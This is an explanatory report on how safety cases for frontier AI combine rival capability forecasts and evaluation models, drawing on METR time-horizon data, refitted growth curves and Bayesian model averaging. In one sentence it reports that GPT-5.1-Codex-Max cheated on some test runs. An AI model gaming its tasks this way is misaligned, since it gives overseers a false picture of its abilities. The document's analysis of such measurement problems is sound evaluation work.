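# Combining competing capability forecasts and evaluation models in safety arguments

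## Why safety arguments contain rival forecasts and evaluation models

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and other industries, from carmaking to healthcare, have since adopted it. Around 2024, researchers began adapting it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies. Such a case often relies on a statistical measurement of what the system can do and a statistical forecast of what it or its successors will soon be able to do. Several reasonable methods exist for each, and they can fit the same data about equally well yet produce sharply different results for the next six months.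 Anyone who relies on the safety case has to decide how to handle those differences.

### The two places where a model enters

The simplest safety case for an AI system is an inability argument, the claim that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from control arguments, in which the system has the ability but safeguards keep it in check, and trustworthiness arguments, in which the system has the ability but will not use it. In the paper's worked example, the top-level claim that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" rests on two narrower claims, that the system would not help attackers who use conventional methods and that it creates no risk of novel attacks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument, which divides the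 claim of inability into several red lines and requires evidence that the system has crossed none of them.

Developers' own policies contain lines of this sort, called capability thresholds. These are levels of ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards or to a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out several, with the safeguards each would require. One concerns AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, this threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

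"Observe or expect" covers two claims, each of which requires a model. The first is that the system lacks a dangerous ability now. The developer can't observe an ability directly, so it runs tests and uses an evaluation model, a statistical model that turns test results into an estimate of capability. The second is that the system, or its successor, will still lack the ability at the next test. This requires a trend model, a curve or simulation of how measured capability changes over time.

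The second claim is needed because testing happens at intervals. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes the "safety buffer" that developers try to keep between the abilities they test for and the dangerous ones. If the buffer is smaller than they supposed, the dangerous ability arrives before the next scheduled evaluation. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, so six months is a realistic period for such a claim to cover. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

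An assessment of a current model and a forecast about future models can lead to different conclusions about the same threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares two Anthropic documents from November 2026 and points out that both can be true. The technical report on the company's new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said that the company did not consider that model to have met the research-acceleration threshold. A financial filing dated the following day said that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models".

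In November 2025, for example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured the model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. METR had introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has the AI system attempt the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to relate the chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 percent. The fitted curve is the evaluation model, and it put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes.

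For the trend model, METR estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had grown in previous years and projected that growth forward. It made the projection deliberately aggressive, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had had an equally capable model in-house for some time. The upper bound was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought even a 20-hour horizon would fall short of what its catastrophic scenarios required, so it judged the risk from further development low as long as the trend held.

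### Uncertainty inside a model and uncertainty about the model

A parameter is a quantity in a model that is estimated from data. In a trend model with steady exponential growth, the important parameter is the doubling time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max landed between the predictions of two trends that METR had discussed before, with doubling times of seven months and four months. From a starting horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, six months of growth gives a horizon of about 4 hours 50 minutes at the slower rate and about 7 hours 40 minutes at the faster rate. Both figures are based on exponential growth, so the gap between them reflects uncertainty about a parameter.

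Evaluation models also have a lot of parameter uncertainty. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates such ranges by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the test data at random many times, refitting the curve each time and measuring how much the estimate varies. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors admitted in a later METR note on its limitations to having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

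More tasks would narrow these ranges by reducing uncertainty about the forecasting model's parameters, but would do much less to settle whether growth is exponential, which is uncertainty about the model itself. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max treated the two separately. It described its upper bound, the 97.5th percentile of the bootstrapped forecasts, as a "within-model" projection. METR also said it could not rule out a significant break in the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. The assessment therefore estimates how high the horizon might go if the trend holds, but not how likely the trend is to hold, which METR said it hoped to assess better in future with developers' help.

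The choice of evaluation model also matters. METR's logistic curve has only two parameters and cannot fit success on easy and hard tasks separately, so a system that improves on the hardest tasks can get a *shorter* 80 percent horizon. According to the limitations note, a more flexible curve would be better, but there are too few tasks to fit one. Choices about the data also shift the estimate. When METR dropped seven faulty tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting the runs in which the model had cheated as successes took it to 3 hours 50 minutes. Neither change would have altered METR's conclusion, because the danger level was far enough away, but such changes might matter closer to a threshold.

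### Where the rivals come from

Rival forecasts are often different curves fitted to the same data. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. This fit is decent evidence about the past but weaker evidence about the future, because the early part of a curve that eventually levels off looks just like an exponential, and METR found that small changes in the early data could wildly change the eventual ceiling. On the other hand, an AI system able to do any intellectual task a person can do would arguably have no upper limit on its time horizon, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point.

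Forecasters also disagree about how to measure capability. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's own data to estimate the longest task on which an AI system is still more reliable than the human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50 percent horizon over the same period. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* doesn't use task length and instead combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into a single scale. METR also found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its main task suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

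Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that to say AI is improving exponentially, or has stalled, we need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for temperature, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. If Lewis is right, forecasters disagree partly about units, and more data of the same kind will not settle the disagreement. A safety case can avoid part of this problem by stating its threshold on one particular measure, but it must then show that crossing that threshold is related to becoming dangerous.

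People who agree on the measure and on the curve so far may still disagree about what caused it, and therefore about whether it should continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post on the tenfold yearly growth that METR's data had begun to show, treats the fast pace as temporary. On this view, much of the speed came from putting more computing power into reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. In Cotra's account, by contrast, AI helps researchers produce better AI sooner, and the better AI speeds them up again. She allows that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones go, which slows progress, but she expects the acceleration to compound by default.

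*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The temporary-burst account could still be right, because improvement can be rapid even as it slows somewhat, and the account's deadline runs through 2027.

Inside access does not necessarily settle such questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive confidential evidence, much of which had more than one plausible interpretation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the disagreement among forecasters to different definitions, but also finds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same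 data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

### Two ways of combining rivals

One option is to keep the rival models separate and give each a weight, meaning its share of belief or influence in the combined forecast. In Bayesian model averaging, the weight is the probability that a model is the true one given the data; other schemes choose whichever weights predict best. Climate scientists and epidemiologists already combine models this way. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and concluded that the field should expect to need many models and welcome them. Agreement between models built on different assumptions is reassuring, and disagreement helps analysts learn which assumptions matter most. One limitation is that a possibility nobody has modeled gets no weight.

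The other option, called embedding, is to build a larger model with extra parameters that becomes each rival at particular values of those parameters. Suppose that each doubling of the time horizon takes a fixed multiple of the time the previous one took. If the multiple is 1, growth is a steady exponential. Below 1 growth accelerates, and above 1 it slows, though a true plateau would need another parameter for the ceiling. Choosing between the rivals then means estimating the multiple, and the larger model also covers the cases in between. But this works only if the data are informative enough to estimate it. The forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a parameter of this kind. According to the METR limitations note, changing it can move the arrival of an AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050. Larger models also take more computing,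 sometimes more than is feasible.

### A running example

The example below illustrates the two methods with invented numbers. A developer has tested its newest system and found it below a capability threshold. The next test is six months away, and the developer must argue in its safety case that neither this system nor a successor will cross the threshold before then. Its forecasters have three trend models, all of which fit the results so far fairly well.

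| Trend model | What it assumes | Probability of crossing within six months | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Growth is about to level off | 2 percent | 0.2 |
| Steady exponential | The doubling time stays constant | 10 percent | 0.5 |
| Accelerating | Each doubling takes less time than the last | 60 percent | 0.3 |

Each probability allows for uncertainty about that model's own parameters. The steady exponential gives 10 percent because the system crosses the threshold within the forecast period in about a tenth of the plausible combinations of doubling time and present capability. Only the weights in the last column reflect uncertainty about which model is right. They are the developer's degrees of belief before any new test results, and because they add up to 1, they assign zero probability to any fourth model.

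A developer who included only the plateau model in the safety case could report a 2 percent chance of crossing the threshold, while a critic who applied the accelerating model to the same test results would estimate 60 percent.

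## How rival models of the same test results diverge

METR's software tasks make a good case study because METR publishes its results and several outside analysts have refitted them. METR's evaluation model is a success curve for each AI system, and its trend model is a line through the horizons of successive systems. Analysts have proposed replacements for both. Changing the success curve typically moves a system's horizon by tens of percent, equivalent to a few months of progress at the recent pace, while changing the trend line can move a forecast by years.

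### METR's success curve and trend line

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Each AI system attempts each task several times. METR's March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, by the statistician Alexander Barry, gives the formula for the success curve, which is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task in human time. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each system, and every other horizon follows from these two numbers. The 80 percent horizon, for instance, is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a system with a 50 percent horizon of two hours has an 80 percent horizon of 30 minutes if β is 1, but only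 seven and a half minutes if β is 0.5.

METR then plots the logarithm of h against each system's release date and draws a straight line through the points. A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. The doubling time was about seven months over the whole period from 2019 to 2025 and about four months for more recent systems. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated it at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. They found that the best public systems reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

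The 3.6-month figure applies to tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't show how fast AI systems are improving at the kind of judgment that more open-ended tasks require. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some of these open-ended tasks from the same update. In one, AI systems designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

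METR's success curve doesn't use release dates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the exponential growth is therefore a pattern in the estimates, not an assumption built into them. But the trend line does assume a shape for future growth, and METR's headline analysis allows only one shape.

### Four curves with the same past

In February 2026 Jonas Moss, whose critique Nguyen and Fithian cite, replaced both of METR's models with a single item response model and tried four shapes of growth in it. Item response models come from educational testing, where a student's percentage score depends on which questions are on the exam, so they estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. Moss's model gives each AI system an ability, and each task a difficulty and a "discrimination", which is how sharply the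 task separates strong systems from weak ones. METR's curve instead has a separate slope for each AI system.

METR's curve also treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Moss modelled difficulty as rising linearly with the logarithm of human time, plus a random component for each task. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI systems as an average task 4.7 times as long, and a task two standard deviations harder was as hard as one about 23 times as long. METR's own results show the same scatter. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

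Moss then modeled ability as a function of release date, with a random component for each AI system, since nobody thinks that all systems released on the same day are equally able. The four functions were as follows:

- A linear rise in ability, which corresponds to a steady exponential in the time horizon.
- A quadratic rise, chosen as the simplest function that goes faster than exponential.
- A power law, which can bend either way but came out faster than exponential when fitted.
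- A saturating curve, which levels off.

All four fitted the data, which ran up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about equally well. Moss compared them by how well each predicted results left out of the fitting, using a score that adds up the logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to what happened. The scores differed by about 6 points at most. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.067 for all four. (Turning such scores into weights takes a further rule, and because the scores are logarithms, six points could count for a lot under some rules.)

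Moss's forecasts differed widely on when the 50 percent horizon would reach 125 years of human work, a figure associated with the AI Futures Project's forecast of automated coding. The mean date was July 2032 for the linear curve and December 2029 for the quadratic. The saturating curve almost never reached 125 years, or even one month. Moss concluded that the answer depends heavily on one's priors, the beliefs about shapes and parameters that a Bayesian analysis starts from. AI coding assistants had picked the parameter priors for this analysis, and Moss thought their choices looked reasonable enough.

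The models nearly tie because analysts usually compute this score by leaving out one result at a time. The system's other results stay in, and they determine its estimated ability whatever the growth curve looks like. The score therefore mainly tests how well a model predicts which tasks a system will pass. The shape of growth matters only for how the abilities of a couple of dozen systems change over time, so thousands of extra test runs on the same systems would hardly help distinguish one curve from another. Leaving out the newest systems entirely and predicting their abilities would be a more relevant test, although it would leave even fewer points to fit.

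Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the four curves would probably fit the earlier years badly. Kwa guessed that the linear curve and a power law slightly faster than linear would fit best. Moss refitted all four to the full data and found them even closer, within about 3 points of each other. The longer series has a visible kink, with slower growth before Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, and none of the smooth curves fits it well. Moss also doubted that such old data should count for much in a forecast. The two therefore disagreed partly about which period of data should guide the forecast, which can't be settled by comparing how well the curves fit.

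### Two meanings of 80 percent reliability

Tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty that "the length of task that the system completes 80 percent of the time" can mean two things. The *typical* horizon is for a task of average difficulty for its length. The *marginal* horizon is for a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length, including very hard ones. In Moss's model, the two are equal at 50 percent because the hard and easy tasks balance out. At 80 percent, hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it, so the marginal horizon is shorter by a factor of about ten or more. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's linear model gave a typical horizon of about 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR had reported about 15 minutes.

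Moss first took METR's figure to be the typical kind. Kwa answered that METR reads the 80 percent point off its success curve. Since METR fits that curve to every attempt at every task, easy and hard, Kwa thought the figure was closer to the marginal kind. Barry agreed with Kwa on this, and with Moss that marginal is the right kind to want. But Barry's own Bayesian model, which also gave marginal horizons, put the 80 percent figures for recent systems at about twice METR's rather than far below them.

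Barry said the difference arose because Moss had pooled measured and estimated task lengths. For some tasks METR has timed people who finished them, and for others a researcher estimated the time. Errors in the estimates look like real variation in difficulty, which widens the spread and shortens the marginal horizon. Moss accepted that this could explain the difference. The problem is worst for long tasks, where it also matters most, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

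The choice of definition shifts the whole curve without changing its slope, so it affects forecasts less than one might expect. Moss averaged the quadratic and power-law curves to estimate when the 80 percent horizon would reach 125 years. The mean date was about June 2030 under the typical definition and April 2031 under the marginal one.

For a safety case, though, the marginal horizon can mislead. It suits an employer who wants to know whether an AI system will manage a random task. An inability argument has to rule out success on particular dangerous tasks, some of which may be unusually easy for AI systems given their length. A system with a marginal 80 percent horizon of a few minutes can still reliably complete some tasks that take people hours.

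### Changing the success curve

In a note for METR, Barry analyzed the same task results in different ways. The note focused on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, because that model's time horizon of about 12 hours was nearest the upper end of the task suite, where the data constrain the curve least.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
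|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Use curves of a different shape | Falls by up to about 35 percent |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | Falls by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | Falls by roughly 10 to 15 percent |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Falls by perhaps 25 to 40 percent, very uncertain |

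The top row is the oddest, since making a system's results strictly better reduces its measured horizon. The logistic curve implies near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. Fitting a few such failures requires a shallower curve, which reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. There are too few tasks beyond 20 hours to correct this.

Barry also scored the curves on families of tasks left out of the fitting. The best was a logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI systems, which suggests that METR's separate slopes mostly add noise. Most reasonable alternatives lowered the 50 percent horizon, but the estimates stayed within METR's published ranges, which often span a factor of two in each direction. Barry thought task selection was a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these choices.

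Nguyen and Fithian started from Barry's shared-slope curve and relaxed another assumption, that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Using the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, they replaced the straight line with a spline (a flexible curve made of joined pieces) that was never allowed to fall. They fitted the spline on its own and inside an item response model, which also allowed for repeated attempts tending to have the same outcome. All attempts succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of the sets of repeated attempts, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if attempts were independent.

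The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a 3-minute task and a 30-minute task are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart. Moss had also looked for curvature and judged the straight line a decent fit. On held-out task families, both of Nguyen and Fithian's versions did better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the old and new success curves are nearly the same.

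So the spline does little to correct recent horizons, but it gives a reason for caution about longer ones. The relationship may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, and if it flattens again, horizons could rise sharply without much improvement in the systems. Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability estimates, suitably rescaled, matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of a general ability score than of the length of task that AI systems can do.

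*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how uncertainty in the human times affects the horizons and the doubling time. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, whereas most of Barry's adjustments lowered them. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because the longest tasks would then look shorter than they are. The data to check this were not public.

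Converting these errors to units of time makes them easier to compare with the disagreement about growth curves. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 35 percent cut in the horizon equals a little over two months of progress, and a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four. Both are small compared with the two and a half years between Moss's linear and quadratic dates, but significant for a developer whose next test is six months away.

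### Forecasts that later results have tested

A few of the forecasts from early 2026 are now old enough to check, and the clearest case is a forecast of a plateau. METR had argued that the data showed no sign of a slowdown. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the time horizons of 15 leading systems up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their fit put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

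That comparison is weaker than it looks because the two fits use different measures of error. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid by minimising squared error in the horizon itself, so the few largest recent values dominated the fit. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10 percent error counts the same at two minutes as at two hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that the curves are not directly comparable.

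The fit does imply a definite forecast, however. The curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that date with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so if the curve passes close to it, the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. In December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR had published a slightly higher estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though its range was wide enough to be consistent with the curve. The simple sigmoid's forecast proved wrong within about a month of the paper's appearance. By early March, METR had corrected a fitting mistake that inflated recent horizons, and it put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even when METR dropped the public tasks and corrected for errors in task lengths, the lowest estimate in its note for that system was 5 hours 9 minutes, which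 is still above the implied ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model that is harder to refute. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for the later training that teaches it to reason step by step. They proved that a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points can look exponential for a long time, as each new technology takes over from the last, and then flatten once the final one runs out. Their fit put the inflection for reasoning at 6 June 2026, and its projections matched METR's exponential until about July of that year. Growth at a 3.6-month doubling time in November is evidence against a slowdown that soon, although METR's rate also reflects systems from before June. But the paper allows for new breakthroughs to restart growth, so a defender of the model can explain continued progress by saying that one arrived.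 The paper's stated aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to provide a rigorous alternative.

*METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, but this is also unconfirmed so far. In November, METR reported the same tenfold yearly pace that the post described at the start of 2026.

In January, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she called this much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November figure of 27 hours, extended to the end of December at the same growth rate, comes to about 35, which is within her original range and far below her revision. The November tasks are new, so the two figures are not strictly on one scale,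 and Cotra had doubted that METR would be able to measure such long horizons by then at all. Still, one very noisy estimate near the end of the task suite seems to have moved her forecast too far.

These results don't distinguish Moss's linear curve from the quadratic. The doubling time has fallen by about 10 percent, from about four months to 3.6. That is consistent with mild acceleration, but ErnestScribbler got a difference of about the same size by treating the human times differently, and METR had also changed its tasks. The results don't rule out the saturating curve either, because the best systems in November were still well short of its ceiling, which was somewhere below one month of work in Moss's fit.

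This matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. Suppose the doubling time is 3.6 months now and each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Over six months the horizon grows 3.3-fold, compared with 3.2-fold with a constant doubling time. At 36 months the accelerating curve reaches infinity, while the steady one has grown about a thousandfold. A six-month safety case can therefore tolerate considerable doubt about gentle curvature. If two forecasters give 10 percent and 60 percent for the same threshold over that period, as in the invented example, at least one of them must be assuming much sharper acceleration, or they must disagree about where the system stands today.

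## Weighting rival models by Bayesian model averaging

If three trend models put the chance of crossing a threshold at 2, 10 and 60 percent, a developer can use Bayesian model averaging to combine them into one figure instead of leaving readers to choose. The method treats the choice of model as another unknown, like the doubling time, and gives each model a probability. It goes back at least to 1978, according to Steel's *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2019). In *Bayesian model averaging*, Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) recommend it because analysts usually select one model and then proceed as if it had generated the data, which makes their conclusions overconfident and their decisions riskier than they realise.

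### From starting weights to a combined forecast

The calculation starts with a prior weight P(M) for each model. In the running example, the weights are 0.2 for the plateau model, 0.5 for the steady exponential model and 0.3 for the accelerating model.

The next ingredient is the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gave to the observed data, averaged over its prior for its parameters. Suppose the steady exponential allowed only three doubling times, of three, four and seven months, with prior probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Suppose also that the new results had a probability of 0.02 under the first doubling time, 0.06 under the second and 0.01 under the third. The marginal likelihood would be 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.25 × 0.01, or 0.0375. Real models allow a continuous range of values for their parameters θ, so the sum becomes an integral, which can be costly to compute:

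p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

Bayes' rule then gives each model k a posterior weight, in proportion to its prior weight times its marginal likelihood:

P(Mₖ | D) = P(Mₖ) p(D | Mₖ) / Σⱼ P(Mⱼ) p(D | Mⱼ)

The combined forecast is the sum of the models' own forecasts, each multiplied by its weight:

P(crossing | D) = Σₖ P(Mₖ | D) × P(crossing | Mₖ, D)

With the starting weights, the chance of crossing is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.60, which is 23.4 percent. Now suppose results arrive for several newly released systems, and the marginal likelihoods of the plateau, steady and accelerating models are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3. Only the ratio matters, because any common factor cancels in Bayes' rule. The new results would also change each model's forecast a little, but the forecasts in the table stay at 2, 10 and 60 percent to keep the arithmetic simple.

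| Trend model | Starting weight | Relative marginal likelihood | Product | New weight | Contribution to the chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.2 points |
| Steady exponential | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 4.8 points |
| Accelerating | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 25.7 points |

The chance of crossing rises to about 31 percent, and the accelerating model accounts for about 84 percent of that figure. If the developer removed that model and divided its weight proportionally between the other two, the chance would fall to about 9 percent. The argument over this threshold is therefore almost entirely about how much weight the accelerating model should get.

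The evidence behind the change is weak. The Bayes factor, which is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, favors the accelerating model over the steady exponential by only 1.5. *Bayesian Model Selection, Model Comparison, and Model Averaging* (Hollenbach and Montgomery, 2019) describes a conventional scale on which a factor of 3 is "substantial" and anything above 10 is "strong". Most of the accelerating model's weight still comes from the 0.3 that the developer gave it at the start.

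### Uncertainty within models and between them

The same weights also show how much of the total uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. If model k has weight wₖ and forecasts a quantity with mean mₖ and variance Vₖ, and m is the weighted average of the means, then

total variance = Σₖ wₖVₖ + Σₖ wₖ(mₖ − m)²

The left-hand sum is the average uncertainty within the models, and the right-hand sum is the spread between their central forecasts. Suppose the threshold in the example lies two doublings of the time horizon above the newest system, and the plateau, steady and accelerating models expect 1.0, 1.4 and 2.1 doublings in six months, each with a standard deviation of half a doubling. If the errors follow a bell curve, these figures roughly reproduce the 2, 10 and 60 percent in the example. With the starting weights, the variance within models is 0.25 and the variance between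 them is about 0.16, or nearly two fifths of the total. If the developer ran enough extra tasks to halve every model's standard deviation, the variance within models would drop to about 0.06, but the variance between them would stay at about 0.16.

The between-model part of the uncertainty can be large even when the rival models look similar. Steel describes a study of capital punishment in the United States that compared 20 statistical models, built from different combinations of four modelling choices. Their estimates ranged from 63.6 net lives lost per execution to 20.9 net lives saved. A researcher who used only one of the 20 models would have reported an error range that did not reflect this variation between models.

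Averaging forecast better than selecting a single model in one of Hoeting and colleagues' examples, a clinical trial of 312 patients with a liver disease. *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, 2006) reports that the most probable single model held only 17 percent of the total probability. The analysts fitted the models to half of the data and tested them on the other half. Of the patients whom the averaged forecast put in the highest risk group, 81 percent died, compared with 75 percent for a model chosen by a standard selection procedure and 72 percent for the most probable single model. In a comment published with Hoeting and colleagues' paper, the statistician David Draper noted that these percentages had standard errors of five or six points, and judged the advantage "not large in practical terms". The models in that trial differed only in which medical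 measurements they included. Averaging can help more when trend models disagree about the shape of growth, but bad weights would also do more harm.

### One true model on a complete list

The arithmetic is ordinary probability theory, so any objection must be to the assumptions. The weights add up to 1 because the method assumes that exactly one of the listed models is true. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls the method "soft model selection" and argues that the weights only reflect having too little data to identify the one model that generated all of it.

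Statisticians call a problem M-closed when the true model is on the list but unknown. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) note in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that Bayesian model averaging is optimal in this case if the priors are correct. This means that if we repeatedly drew a model from the list with the stated prior probabilities, drew its parameters from the stated priors, and generated data from it, no other way of weighting the models would forecast those data better on average. The guarantee therefore depends on the priors for each model's parameters as well as on the list.

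AI trend models don't meet these conditions. If growth stays steady for four months and then levels off, neither the plateau model nor the steady exponential fits the whole record. The kink in METR's series makes it hard to believe that any one of Moss's smooth curves generated all of it. In the M-open case, the analyst knows that the true model is missing from the list but lacks the time, expertise or computing power to write it down. Steel considers this the more realistic description of economics, and it seems to fit AI at least as well.

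Steel is nonetheless comfortable using the method there. He prefers to read a prior weight as a belief that a model would be a useful proxy for the process that generated the data, rather than a belief that it is that process. This makes it less awkward to give a probability of 0.5 to a curve that everyone knows is false. But two models can both be useful proxies, so their weights need not add up to 1. The marginal likelihood is also still the probability of the data *if that model were true*, so Steel's reading makes the starting weights easier to defend without changing how the method updates them on data.

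However they are interpreted, the weights only compare the listed models with each other. If each of the three trend models had assigned the new results a probability a million times lower, the posterior weights would be the same. A developer who reports only the weights therefore does not show how well the best listed model fits the results.

### Vague priors inside a model

In Bayesian model averaging, giving a parameter a very wide prior lowers the model's weight, though a forecaster might choose such a prior out of modesty about the parameter's value. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter with a bell-shaped prior centred on 0 with a scale of 10, where the data are likely to put the estimate between −1 and 1. The prior is already practically flat over that range, so increasing the scale to 100 or 1,000 would barely change the parameter estimate or the forecasts. But it would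 divide the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100, respectively.

A prior has to add up to 1, so spreading it over a range ten times as wide makes it about a tenth as high near the values that fit the data. This lowers the marginal likelihood, which is an average over the whole range. Hollenbach and Montgomery point out that if two models were identical except for the width of one prior, the Bayes factor could strongly favour the narrower one even though their predictions were essentially the same. With an infinitely wide prior, the Bayes factor usually doesn't exist.

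In the running example, the accelerating model needs a prior for how quickly doubling times shrink, which past results barely constrain. Suppose the forecasters make this prior ten times wider and the new results rule out all the added values. The model's relative marginal likelihood falls from 3 to 0.3, and its weight from 0.43 to 0.07. It still forecasts a 60 percent chance of crossing, because the new results leave it with the same plausible values as before. But the combined chance drops from 31 percent to about 12 percent. A developer could therefore more than halve the reported risk by choosing a wider prior, which would look like a humble admission of uncertainty.

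This penalty has a reasonable defence. The marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to each result in turn, given only the earlier results. A model with a vague prior forecast the first few results badly, so the penalty reflects a real failure. But the model made those forecasts with little or no data, and a safety case depends on how well it forecasts now.

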